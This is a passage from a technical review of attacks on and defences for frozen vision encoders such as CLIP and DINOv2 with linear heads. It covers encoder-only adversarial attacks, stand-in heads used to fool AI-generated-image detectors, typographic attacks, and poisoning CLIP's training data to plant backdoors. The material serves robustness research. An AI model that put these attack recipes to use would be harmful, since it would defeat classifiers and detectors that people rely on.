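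Training the head can still find directions in which the features move less, or shrink the weights so that errors add less to the loss. Both can reduce clean accuracy. With CLIP features, the adversarially trained head classified 74.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 85% for CLIP's zero-shot head, with no training on the dataset. Full fine-tuning can shrink R(x) by changing g, and LoRA can do the same to a lesser extent.

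### Does starting from CLIP help?

Hua and colleagues found that, after full adversarial fine-tuning, the network that started from CLIP had lower clean and robust accuracy on both datasets than the one that started from ImageNet, despite CLIP's large training set. They recommend a smaller robust encoder over a larger ordinary one.

Their CIFAR-10 results are good evidence for this, but several of their Caltech-256 results look like failed training runs. With LoRA on CLIP, clean and robust accuracy were both exactly 4.86%, and prompt tuning had the same robust accuracy. Most likely, these networks assigned every attacked image to the same class. LoRA also failed with the ordinary ImageNet encoder, reaching about 1% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. These runs show that training at 8/255 on 57 images per class is difficult, but they don't measure how robust a low-rank correction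 can make CLIP.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, LoRA came within about 4 percentage points of full fine-tuning in robust accuracy when starting from CLIP weights, and within 3 when starting from ImageNet weights. Hua and colleagues' general claim that methods with few trainable weights fail or fall far behind is therefore too pessimistic about LoRA on this dataset. The loss in clean accuracy was larger for CLIP, at 69.4% with LoRA against 78.5% with full fine-tuning. These results use an attack budget of 8/255, which is higher than in most work on CLIP, and the comparison might differ at 1/255 or 2/255.

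### What happens to an encoder that is already robust

Fine-tuning can remove more robustness when the encoder is robust from the start. Nern and colleagues used only clean images to adapt the two robust encoders described earlier. They compared linear probing, full fine-tuning, and training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Each cell again shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy.

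| Encoder | Task | Linear probing | Fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
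| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

With the CIFAR-100 encoder, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 11 to 23 points but destroyed much of the robustness. The fine-tuned network's sensitivity score on CIFAR-10, the average largest feature displacement, rose from 0.98 to 8.93. Ordinary training reinforces any pattern that helps classify clean pictures, including fragile ones that the earlier adversarial training had suppressed.

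The ImageNet encoder showed the opposite result. With the encoder frozen, robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was zero. Fine-tuning without adversarial examples raised it to 63.5% and lowered the sensitivity score from 53.2 to 9.0. The frozen encoder had little robustness for fine-tuning to destroy because the Fashion-MNIST images were so unlike its training images.

Nern and colleagues suggest that a high sensitivity score on the new task may indicate that the encoder needs fine-tuning. The six cases fit that rule, but the scores aren't comparable between encoders, and the attacks on the ImageNet encoder used a budget of 1/255 instead of 8/255. The weaker attack may explain some of the difference between the two halves of the table.

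Hua and colleagues' results make this more likely. Their ViT and Swin encoders had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255, and they attacked the adapted classifiers at 8/255. After ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 9.6% for the ViT and 0.9% for Swin, compared with about 20% and 22% after linear probing. Their encoders and training settings also differ from those of Nern and colleagues, but fine-tuning may well leave enough robustness to resist attacks at 1/255 and not at 8/255.

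The next table shows robust accuracy for the Swin encoder, with ordinary and with adversarial training on the new task.

| What training changes | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Caltech-256, ordinary | Caltech-256, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head only | 21.9% | 37.3% | 47.1% | 54.5% |
| Head and LoRA | 13.5% | 56.9% | 1.5% | 50.3% |
| All weights | 0.9% | 59.1% | 0.2% | 49.1% |

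On Caltech-256, ordinary linear probing was nearly as robust as adversarial linear probing, while full fine-tuning removed almost all of the encoder's robustness, which then had to be rebuilt. LoRA also preserved very little robustness, even though it leaves the original weight matrices unchanged, because its low-rank correction changes the encoder's output.

Robust accuracy after adversarial training doesn't always show where the robustness came from. On Caltech-256, the head-only and fully fine-tuned classifiers differ by only about 5 points, but the head-only classifier depends almost entirely on the encoder's earlier training. Hua and colleagues' results on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of dog breeds, illustrate the effect of this dependence. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the perturbation budget used in the encoder's earlier training, the adversarially trained head had 73.5% accuracy, higher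 than any method that started from a randomly initialised head and also updated the encoder. At 8/255 its accuracy was 30.9%, lower than all of those methods except full fine-tuning.

### Predicting when a frozen encoder is enough

The comparison seems to depend largely on how well the encoder's features fit the new task. A linear head that separates the classes well can also benefit from the encoder's stability. When the classes are poorly separated, correct predictions tend to have narrow margins, so even a small feature displacement will flip them.

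Hua and colleagues tested whether ordinary clean accuracy could predict which approach would be more robust. For each dataset they calculated how linear probing (LP) compares with full fine-tuning (FT), first in clean accuracy after ordinary training and then in robust accuracy after adversarial training:

$$a=\frac{\text{acc}(LP)-\text{acc}(FT)}{\text{acc}(FT)}\qquad r=\frac{\text{rob}(LP)-\text{rob}(FT)}{\text{rob}(FT)}$$

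Linear probing can be more robust than fine-tuning even when it is slightly less accurate on clean images. For Swin on Caltech-256, clean accuracy was 85.0% with linear probing and 87.9% with fine-tuning (a = −0.03), but robust accuracy was 54.5% with linear probing and 49.1% with fine-tuning (r = +0.11). On CIFAR-10, linear probing was worse on both measures (a = −0.08, r = −0.37).

Over five datasets and 51 trained models, the correlation between a and r was 0.896. This is useful in practice because a developer can measure a without adversarial training. However, the evidence is weaker than one might expect from 51 models, because Hua and colleagues paired every linear-probing run with every fine-tuning run on the same dataset. Six runs of one and five of the other therefore produce 30 points on the graph. Because these points share models, they are far from independent, and most of the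 useful variation is between the five datasets.

Stanford Dogs, one of the five datasets, consists of photographs from ImageNet, which the encoder was trained on. The encoder may have seen many of the test pictures, which would make the task unusually favourable to frozen features.

### Training a robust head first

A head that suits the encoder can also be a starting point for further training. Hua and colleagues' version, robust linear initialisation, first trains the head adversarially on the frozen robust encoder, then continues adversarial training with some or all of the encoder's weights unfrozen.

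The usual alternative is to start with a random head, but the early updates can then damage the encoder. As in an attack, the gradient that reaches the features is a combination of the head's weight vectors, so a random head initially pushes the features in directions unrelated to the classes. A good head pushes them in meaningful directions, and pushes less on images it already classifies confidently.

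With full adversarial fine-tuning of Swin, robust initialisation raised average clean accuracy over the five datasets from 76.3% to 84.0%. It also raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0%, with perturbation limits of 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others.

| Dataset | Random head | Robust head | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 54.9% | 56.3% | 1.4 |
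| CIFAR-100 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 0.9 |
| Caltech-256 | 62.6% | 70.4% | 7.8 |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 49.7% | 52.1% | 2.4 |
| Stanford Dogs | 42.5% | 73.5% | 31.0 |

Most of the average gain comes from Stanford Dogs. Without it, the average gain falls from 8.7 points to 3.1. On Stanford Dogs, the fine-tuned network had the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained head on the frozen encoder, and the same robust accuracy under AutoAttack at both budgets. Apparently, fine-tuning the whole encoder changed almost nothing there, and the large gain came from avoiding the damage caused by starting with a random head.

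Starting full adversarial fine-tuning from a head trained on clean images gives part of the benefit of starting from a robust head, with much less computation. On Caltech-256, accuracy under ten-step PGD was 49.1% when fine-tuning started from a random head, 52.9% from a head trained on clean images and 55.4% from a robust head. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59.1%, 59.3% and 60.9%.

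## Attacks that need the encoder but not the head

An attacker who has never seen the head $W$ can still download the encoder and compute the features $g(x)$ of any image, along with their Jacobian $J_g(x)$. The head affects a white-box attack's gradient only through the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, a short vector with one entry per feature.

An attacker without W can choose some function h of the features and follow its gradient instead:

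$$\nabla_x\, h(g(x)) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z h(z), \qquad z = g(x)$$

Researchers call such attacks downstream-agnostic because they are meant to fool any classifier built on the encoder, whatever its task. The published attacks differ mainly in their choice of h. Their success depends on whether h moves the features in a direction that changes the hidden head's output.

### Pushing the features away from their clean position

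The simplest choice is to move the features as far as possible from where they started. Inkawhich and colleagues do this by minimising the cosine between the attacked and the clean features:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)$$

With a budget of 16/255, the attack reduced the accuracy of zero-shot heads on six CLIP encoders to between 0% and 8.2% across four tasks.

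Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, first subtract the average feature vector μ of a set of images:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \cos\big(g(x+\delta)-\mu,\ g(x)-\mu\big)$$

Encoders like CLIP place all image vectors in a narrow cone. Even unrelated images therefore have a fairly high cosine similarity, mostly because their vectors share a component. Subtracting μ removes that component, so the cosine measures what distinguishes one image from another.

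Pulfer and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value and gave their attacks the same root-mean-square change, about 2.6 colour levels. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, the accuracy of CLIP's zero-shot head fell from 55.95% to 0.03%, below the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

They also attacked heads trained on frozen DINOv2 encoders. A vision transformer outputs a vector for each image patch and another, called the class token, that summarises the whole image. The attack can displace either kind of vector. The table gives results for the small DINOv2 encoder on Pascal VOC. The segmentation score measures how well predicted object outlines overlap the true ones.

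| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Displace the class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Displace the patch vectors | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| White-box attack on the classification head | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| White-box attack on the segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Displacing the patch vectors damaged each task almost as much as an attack designed for that task's head. The attack on the segmentation head, by contrast, left the classifier with 40.6% accuracy.

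Hu, Gu and colleagues, in *As firm as their foundations*, also disturb patch representations, using only CLIP's public image encoder. Their attack fooled more than 20 models built on CLIP for segmentation, object detection, captioning and visual question answering. The result shows that one altered image can cause errors across these tasks, but it doesn't measure the effect on a linear classifier.

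A further variant interferes with the encoder's attention, the weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. If A(x) holds these weights for the clean image, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, minimise

$$\sum_{h}\sum_{r,c} A_{h,r,c}(x)\,A_{h,r,c}(x+\delta)$$

where h runs over the attention heads (parallel attention units inside the encoder, unrelated to the linear head) and r and c over the patches. The sum is small when attention has moved to patches that the encoder previously ignored. The full attack adds a term meant to push the final features away from their clean values. The printed formula for that term has the wrong sign and would hold the features in place, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.

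At 8/255, the attention term alone reduced the accuracy of CLIP's zero-shot heads on ImageNet to about 1%, feature displacement alone to 0.1%, and the two together to zero. The attention term therefore adds little when the goal is misclassification, but it mattered more for captioning, where the relations between parts of a picture affect the output.

Displacement has practical limits. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their altered images don't withstand resizing or flipping. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label the classifier gives, and the displaced features may land where no normal image's features lie. Inkawhich and colleagues used this last effect to fool classifiers that reject unfamiliar images. With the largest CLIP vision transformer they tested, on photographs of pets, 98.7% of attacked images scored below a threshold that 95% of clean images passed. An attacker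 can use this to make a system refuse valid images, but not to make it accept a false label.

### One pattern for every image

The attacks described so far compute a new change for each image. In a two-dimensional map of CLIP's features, Inkawhich and colleagues found that images attacked at 8/255 formed a single cluster, separate from their original classes. Such maps can exaggerate clusters, but if many images do move to the same region, one fixed pattern might send them there.

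Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, introduced AdvEncoder, which trains a small network to produce such a pattern. Its main objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau\cos(g(x+\delta),\,g(x))}}{\sum_{x'\neq x}e^{\tau\cos(g(x+\delta),\,g(x'))}}\right]$$

where τ is a scale factor. This is CLIP's contrastive loss turned against the encoder, because it makes an altered image less similar to its own clean version than to other images. The same δ has to work for every x.

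Zhou and colleagues argue that moving an image's features a long way is not enough, since the features can still remain within the same class. They therefore add a term that rewards changes to the image's high-frequency content, meaning its texture and fine detail, on the theory that networks rely heavily on texture.

AdvEncoder was tested on small convolutional encoders trained with 14 self-supervised methods, none of them CLIP. Averaged over all settings, a perturbation of 10/255 succeeded about 76% of the time, and a visible patch covering 3% of the image succeeded about 91% of the time. The closest earlier work was a 2022 method by Ban and Dong, which amplifies activity in an encoder's early layers. On six encoders trained on ImageNet, with STL-10 as the new task, the best versions of Ban and Dong's method succeeded 31–54% of the time, compared with 53–62% for AdvEncoder's perturbation.

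The same group then turned to CLIP. In its image–text setting, an altered photo of a dog might look like a cat to an image classifier and still match the caption "dog". Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AdvCLIP*, therefore push the altered image $\tilde x$ away from both its clean version x and its caption t, and also try to change which images are its neighbours:

$$\min\ \alpha\big[\ell(\tilde x,x)+\lambda\,\ell(\tilde x,t)\big]-\beta\big[D(N_{\tilde x},N_x)+\lambda\,D(N_{\tilde x},N_t)\big]$$

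Here ℓ is the log ratio that AdvEncoder minimises, N is a table of how likely each example is to be another's neighbour, and D measures the difference between two such tables. Two other terms make the result look more natural.

The attack again uses a patch covering 3% of the image, which would be a square about 39 pixels wide on a standard CLIP input. The patch's pixels can take any value, so the results aren't comparable with those for attacks that limit the change to each pixel, for example to 8/255. The table shows the share of images misclassified by heads trained on frozen CLIP features. The attacker made the patches with images from NUS-WIDE or XmediaNet, neither of which is the classifier's own dataset.

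| CLIP encoder | ImageNet, patch from NUS-WIDE | ImageNet, patch from XmediaNet | STL-10, patch from NUS-WIDE | STL-10, patch from XmediaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.0% | 87.7% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 60.4% | 55.7% | 17.8% | 37.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.7% | 74.1% | 98.0% | 21.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 78.9% | 78.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 89.9% | 91.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% |

A universal patch is evidently less dependable than a change computed for each image. On ViT-B/16 and STL-10, changing only the attacker's image collection reduced the error rate from 98.0% to 21.8%. The method has a random element, so results might also vary between runs with the same collection. A single low error rate therefore doesn't show that an encoder resists universal patches.

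### Copying another image's features

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer can't specify it as a row of W, because W is hidden. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, specify it with a picture instead. They choose a target image $x_t$, say of a horse, and look for a small change that gives another image x nearly the same features:

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x_t)\|_2\le\eta,\qquad \|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon$$

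The head receives only the features. If the features of x + δ and $x_t$ matched exactly, W g(x + δ) would equal W g($x_t$) for every W, and any head, linear or not, would give both images the same label. The attacker doesn't need to know the label or even the task.

An approximate match is enough for a linear head. By the flip condition derived earlier, x + δ receives the same label as $x_t$ whenever η is smaller than the normalised margin of $x_t$. An image that the hidden head classifies with a wide margin therefore makes a better target than a borderline one. Matching also avoids the side effect of displacement, because features close to those of an ordinary photograph should not trigger a system that rejects unfamiliar features.

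Lei and colleagues train a network G that computes a separate change for each image:

$$\min_G\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\alpha\,\|g(x+G(x))-g(x_t)\|_2+\|G(x)\|_2\big]$$

They tested it on CLIP ViT-B/32 with heads trained for three ten-class tasks. On average across nine combinations of attacker's dataset and task, the heads gave 96% of the altered images the target image's label. The lowest figure was 67.7%, apparently for a network G trained on CIFAR-10 and a head that classified photographs of animals. In most cases, accuracy on the true labels fell to about 10%, which is the accuracy of a ten-class head that gives every image the same label.

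The paper doesn't give a numerical value for ε, so these rates are hard to compare with the others here. The weight α controls how visible the changes are. Lei and colleagues used a value of 2 in the main experiments and considered the image quality good at that setting. The changes became noticeable at 5.

Most of their other tests used small convolutional encoders trained on CIFAR-10. One of these compared a change computed for each image with a single pattern shared by all:

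| Task | Shared pattern | Separate change for each image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 99.98% |
| STL-10 | 76.1% | 99.9% |
| Animals-10 | 9.1% | 99.97% |

The difference is plausible, because moving many different images onto one point requires a different displacement for each. A universal pattern can succeed more easily when any wrong label counts as a success.

Lei and colleagues present this as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but Inkawhich and colleagues had already steered CLIP's features towards a chosen class in 2023. They started from random noise instead of a photograph, and used the text vector of the class name as the target:

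$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,\psi(t)\big)-\lambda\cos\big(g(x+\delta),\,g(x)\big)$$

For a zero-shot head, the text embedding ψ(t) is essentially the row of W for that class. Every altered noise image received the intended label when the attacker had the right encoder. Matching a target image also works for trained heads and for image encoders that have no paired text encoder.

### Training a stand-in head

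An attacker who can guess the task can also train a substitute for W on the same frozen encoder. Heads that solve the same task with the same features are likely to rely on similar directions, so an attack on the substitute may work on the original.

Musso, Battocchio and colleagues (2026), in *Backbone is All You Need*, tried this on detectors of AI-generated images. Their stand-in head has one layer for the encoder's image features and another for CLIP's text vectors of two sentences, "The image is real" and "The image is fake". Training brings each image's output v close to the output $t_y$ of the sentence that describes it correctly, and keeps it away from the other. The attack then reverses this by maximising

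$$\|v-t_y\|_2-\|v-t_{1-y}\|_2$$

The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. The first only displaces the encoder's features. The second trains a single linear layer on those features and displaces that layer's output. All attacks used a budget of 8/255, and the table shows the share of correctly classified images that each attack caused to be misclassified.

| Attack | Detector on CLIP | Detector on Swin | Detector on DINOv2 |
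|---|---|---|---|
| Displace the encoder's features | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| Displace the output of a stand-in linear layer | 83% | 84% | 49% |
| Full stand-in head | 100% | 99% | 56% |
| White-box PGD | 100% | 100% | 62% |

These detectors had two-layer heads. Against a single-layer head on CLIP, the full method succeeded 98.1% of the time.

Keeping W secret therefore protects a detector only if an attacker can't train a good substitute. With just 100 real and 100 generated images from the detector's own training set, the attack on the CLIP detector still succeeded 98.5% of the time. With images from a different dataset, the rate fell to 85%. When the attacker also didn't know how the owner had augmented the training images, it fell to 70%, well above the 50% for plain displacement.

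### Direction as well as distance

The results on the CLIP detector show what displacement lacks. Suppose an attack moves the features by a vector Δ. The gap between the scores of the correct class y and a rival k changes by

$$(w_y-w_k)\cdot\Delta=\|w_y-w_k\|_2\,\|\Delta\|_2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between Δ and the difference between the two weight vectors. A displacement attack increases the length of Δ but ignores θ. In a space with 768 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.036 with any given vector. It would have to be about 28 times as long to change the gap as much as a displacement in the best direction.

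Real displacements aren't random, and a head with 1,000 classes has competing classes in many directions, which may be why displacement works so well on CLIP's zero-shot heads. A two-class detector has only one competing class. Musso and colleagues found that displacement reduced the CLIP detector's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.54, so it ranked real and fake images little better than chance. The full stand-in attack reversed the ranking, reducing the AUROC to 0.00.

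The stand-in linear layer falls between the two because it has learned to emphasise features that separate real from fake, so displacing its output concentrates the change in those features. The full method also specifies the direction of the displacement. Musso and colleagues credit its success to the combination of text and image features, but their comparison lacks the obvious control of an ordinary two-class stand-in without text, attacked with the usual cross-entropy loss, so the two sentences may serve only as markers for the classes.

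*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) provides separate evidence from linear heads on frozen DINO and DINOv2 encoders. It compares PGD on the complete classifier with a displacement attack, which maximises the Euclidean distance between clean and attacked features. Both attacks used 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. "Retrained" marks a DINO encoder that was trained further to keep its features stable under displacement attacks.

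| Encoder | Task | Clean accuracy | Under displacement | Under PGD on the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | STL-10 | 99% | 20% | 0% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 1% | 0% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, retrained | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 73% | 2% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, retrained | CIFAR-100 | 72% | 55% | 3% |
| DINO ViT-B/16, retrained | STL-10 | 97% | 83% | 23% |

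On ordinary encoders the two attacks are almost equally damaging. On the retrained encoder, CIFAR-10 accuracy is 73% under the displacement attack but 2% under the other. This is probably because the features still move too little to cause errors in an arbitrary direction, but enough to cause them in the direction that the head uses. Alternatively, the displacement attack may have got stuck and missed larger movements. In either case, surviving displacement attacks is poor evidence that a classifier is robust.

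The same table casts doubt on Musso and colleagues' claim that the 56% success rate on DINOv2 is due to the stability of its features. Even their white-box attack succeeded only 62% of the time on DINOv2. But at the same budget, Kowalczuk and colleagues reduced every linear head on an ordinary DINOv2 encoder to 0% accuracy, and Pulfer and colleagues did so with a similar average change. The tasks differ, and a real-or-fake decision may be harder to reverse than a choice among ten objects. Still, the attacks on the DINOv2 detector were probably too weak to measure its robustness. Relative to the white-box attack, the attack using the stand-in head did nearly as well on DINOv2 as on CLIP.

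### Transfer to a different encoder

These attacks assume that the attacker has the right encoder. If the guess is wrong, the altered images must transfer to the encoder the classifier actually uses. Nothing makes two separately trained encoders arrange their features along the same axes, so a direction in one feature space has no meaning in the other. The pixel pattern can still transfer if both encoders have learned to respond to it in related ways.

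Inkawhich and colleagues found substantial transfer at 16/255 using techniques designed to encourage it. They altered images to displace their features in one or more encoders, then tested the images on pet-breed classifiers, which were linear heads trained on other encoders' features. SWAG is a family of encoders that Meta trained on images with hashtags. The table shows the heads' accuracy on the altered images.

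| Encoders used to make the images | Head on DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | Head on SWAG ViT-L/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 11.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 3.2% | 14.7% |
| SWAG ViT-B/16 | 70.3% | 10.6% |
| Two CLIP encoders and DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP encoders and SWAG ViT-B/16 | 30.6% | 4.8% |

A smaller DINOv2 model was a very effective substitute for the DINOv2 encoder, but a smaller SWAG model was no better a substitute for the SWAG encoder than the two CLIP encoders were. Combining encoders from different families worked best for both targets.

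Transfer also varied among CLIP encoders with zero-shot heads. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial images made with one CLIP encoder left the other CLIP models with an average accuracy between 26.6% and 56.0%. Images made with the largest vision transformer transferred best on all four tasks.

Attacks transfer much less between encoders when the changes to the image are smaller. Pulfer and colleagues tested displacement attacks across 18 encoders, including DINOv2, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 colour levels. Transfer was moderate at best and followed no clear pattern. It was more common, but not guaranteed, between different sizes of the same model. Silva and colleagues tested image–text retrieval, in which the encoder matches photographs to captions. Images altered to attack CLIP ViT-B/16 pushed the correct match out of first place about 99% of the time on that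 encoder, but only 6–9% of the time on CLIP's ResNet-101.

Targeted attacks can transfer too, at least between closely related encoders. Lei and colleagues tested small encoders with the same architecture and CIFAR-10 training images but different training methods. Images made to match a target on the SimCLR encoder received the target's label 99.9% of the time on the SwAV encoder. Images made on the SwAV encoder received it 3.6% of the time on an encoder trained with VIbCReg, another self-supervised method.

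Musso and colleagues found that transfer between encoders can also be stronger in one direction than the other. Images made with a stand-in head on CLIP or Swin fooled a detector built on the other of the two about 56% of the time, but fooled a detector built on DINOv2 only 8–10% of the time. Images made on DINOv2 fooled the CLIP detector 31% of the time and the Swin detector 28%. A 56% success rate is close to chance for a two-class detector, but the detectors' AUROC fell to about 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, so the attack still shifted scores somewhat in the intended direction after the change of encoder.

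An owner may also start from a public encoder and then adjust its weights. Pulfer and colleagues made displaced images with the public weights and tested them on versions of the encoders trained further on ImageNet. The figures are classification accuracy under attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. MAE and MSN are self-supervised encoders.

| Encoder | Frozen | Adjusted with LoRA | Fully fine-tuned |
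|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Full fine-tuning made most of the prepared images harmless, but LoRA's small corrections did not. By contrast, when Lei and colleagues fully fine-tuned six of their small encoders on STL-10, between 84% and 100% of the altered images on average still received the target label.

How much fine-tuning changed the weights probably explains much of the difference. Lei and colleagues think it barely altered their encoders, whereas fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, could change the weights much more. An owner can't assume, without testing, that fine-tuning stops attacks made with the public encoder. Even when it does, an attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can run a white-box attack on them.

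## Written words in the image and backdoors in the encoder

The attacks described so far compute a pattern of pixel changes from a copy of an encoder. An attacker can also write a word on the object in the picture, or add a trigger that someone has trained the encoder to recognise. Both changes can be plainly visible, and both exploit associations the encoder learned in training, rather than its sensitivity to tiny changes.

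### How CLIP learned to read

CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so reading those words helps the encoder find the right match. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found units in one of CLIP's convolutional encoders that respond to both an object and its name. One responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and OpenAI reports that writing this string on a picture of a dog could make the classifier label the dog a piggy bank.

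Goh and colleagues named these typographic attacks and tested them on trained linear heads and zero-shot heads. For the trained heads, they printed a short text at the same eight positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The classifier was right on 74.2% of the unaltered pictures. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's class became the top prediction.

| Attacker's class | Text added | Pixels changed | Success on trained linear heads |
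|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers searched for texts that worked well, so a randomly chosen word would probably succeed less often, though a real attacker can also search.

### Why a trained head may weigh words differently

The effect of adding a word to the image depends on the size and direction of the displacement Δ it causes in the features, as with other attacks on a linear head.

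In a zero-shot head, the weight vector $w_k$ for the written class k is the text vector of its name. CLIP's training moved pictures containing a word towards captions containing the same word, so Δ is likely to point towards $w_k$. A trained head learns its weights from labelled pictures, so they have no built-in link to the class name. It can still be vulnerable to written words if it relies on units that respond to both the object and the word. This would explain why "trash" works so well on a head that learned "waste container" from photographs.

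Other features may carry information only about the writing. Training can give these features little weight if words don't help separate the classes, or more weight if one class often appears with a brand name or watermark. Because this depends on the training images, a trained head's behavior can't be predicted from results for the zero-shot head alone.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence that a linear head can separate information about the object in a picture from information about words printed on it. They printed wrong class names on ImageNet pictures and trained one set of linear heads to identify the object and another to identify the word. On features from the last layer, the word heads were over 99% accurate for every CLIP model tested. Training a head on pictures with misleading words might therefore teach it to ignore the words, although the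 word heads' accuracy doesn't show how well this would work.

Changing the weights of a zero-shot head can also help. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) replaced simple descriptions with ones that mentioned added text, such as "an image of a dog with a word cat written on top of it". On 500 altered ImageNet pictures, this improved results by 30% with CLIP's base model and 58% with the large one. But the descriptions named the misleading word, which an owner wouldn't know in advance, and covering every pair of 1,000 classes would take a million descriptions.

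### Newer encoders still read

In 2023, *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* reported that added words reduced the average accuracy of CLIP's zero-shot heads from 61.55% to 34.59%. Hufe and colleagues found that five later encoders, ranging from ViT-B to the much larger ViT-bigG, were also vulnerable. Misleading words reduced the encoders' accuracy on ImageNet pictures from 100 classes from 74–85% to 47–62%. The largest encoder did best, but the second largest did no better than the smallest.

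These accuracies are upper bounds on robustness to typographic attacks, because each picture had only one randomly chosen word. An attacker could try several words, sizes and positions and keep whichever worked.

The attack also works with words that are physically present in the scene. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built SCAM, a benchmark of photographs containing misleading words, copies with the words removed, and copies with the words added back digitally. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), which studies the same attack on household robots, reports that the words in SCAM lowered accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 vision-language models, and that digital words had much the same effect as handwritten ones.

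Hufe and colleagues also tested a CLIP model adapted to diagnose skin lesions. Adding words to the images reduced its zero-shot accuracy in detecting melanoma by up to 22 percentage points.

### Suppressing the parts that read

Hufe and colleagues found that a small number of the encoder's attention heads, all in the second half of the network, attended unusually strongly to areas with text. When they reduced these heads' attention to the image patches, the written word had less influence on the prediction.

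They then stopped up to 10.1% of the attention heads from contributing to the class token, the vector that summarises the picture. Accuracy rose by 17–22 points on ImageNet pictures with misleading words and never fell by as much as one point on clean ImageNet pictures.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to choose which attention heads to suppress with few or no labelled pictures. One version of the method raised average zero-shot accuracy on three sets of photographs with misleading words from 46–55% to 71–76%. It lowered zero-shot accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 81.5% to 81.1%.

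Both methods change the encoder's output without retraining the encoder. Anyone with a trained linear head would therefore need to recompute the features, and preferably refit the head on them, before measuring any benefit.

Neither result shows how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows about them. Such an attacker can search without gradients, as Goh and colleagues did when they tried class names one after another. The lack of a gradient to follow in typographic attacks therefore doesn't rule out a test, although Hufe and colleagues consider one infeasible for that reason. Hufe and colleagues also warn that someone could design inputs that draw more attention from the units that process text.

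### Poisoning the training data

An attacker can also teach CLIP a new association by adding examples to its training data, which is known as data poisoning. If the association makes the model respond in a chosen way to a hidden trigger, it is a backdoor. The trigger is often a small patch. It can be an arbitrary pattern because the encoder learns to respond to it during training, whereas an adversarial patch is computed for a finished encoder.

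Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, first tried to make a model misclassify one particular picture. They paired it with many different captions about the wrong class, such as "basketball", and added the pairs to the training data. The variety matters because training could match a single caption to the picture by moving only the caption's text vector. When there are many captions, it is easier to change the image encoder so that the picture's vector moves instead.

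The researchers trained their own CLIP models from scratch on public datasets rather than tampering with OpenAI's. With three poisoned image-caption pairs among 3 million, a zero-shot head gave the targeted picture the attacker's chosen ImageNet label 40% of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs among 15 million, it did so 20% of the time.

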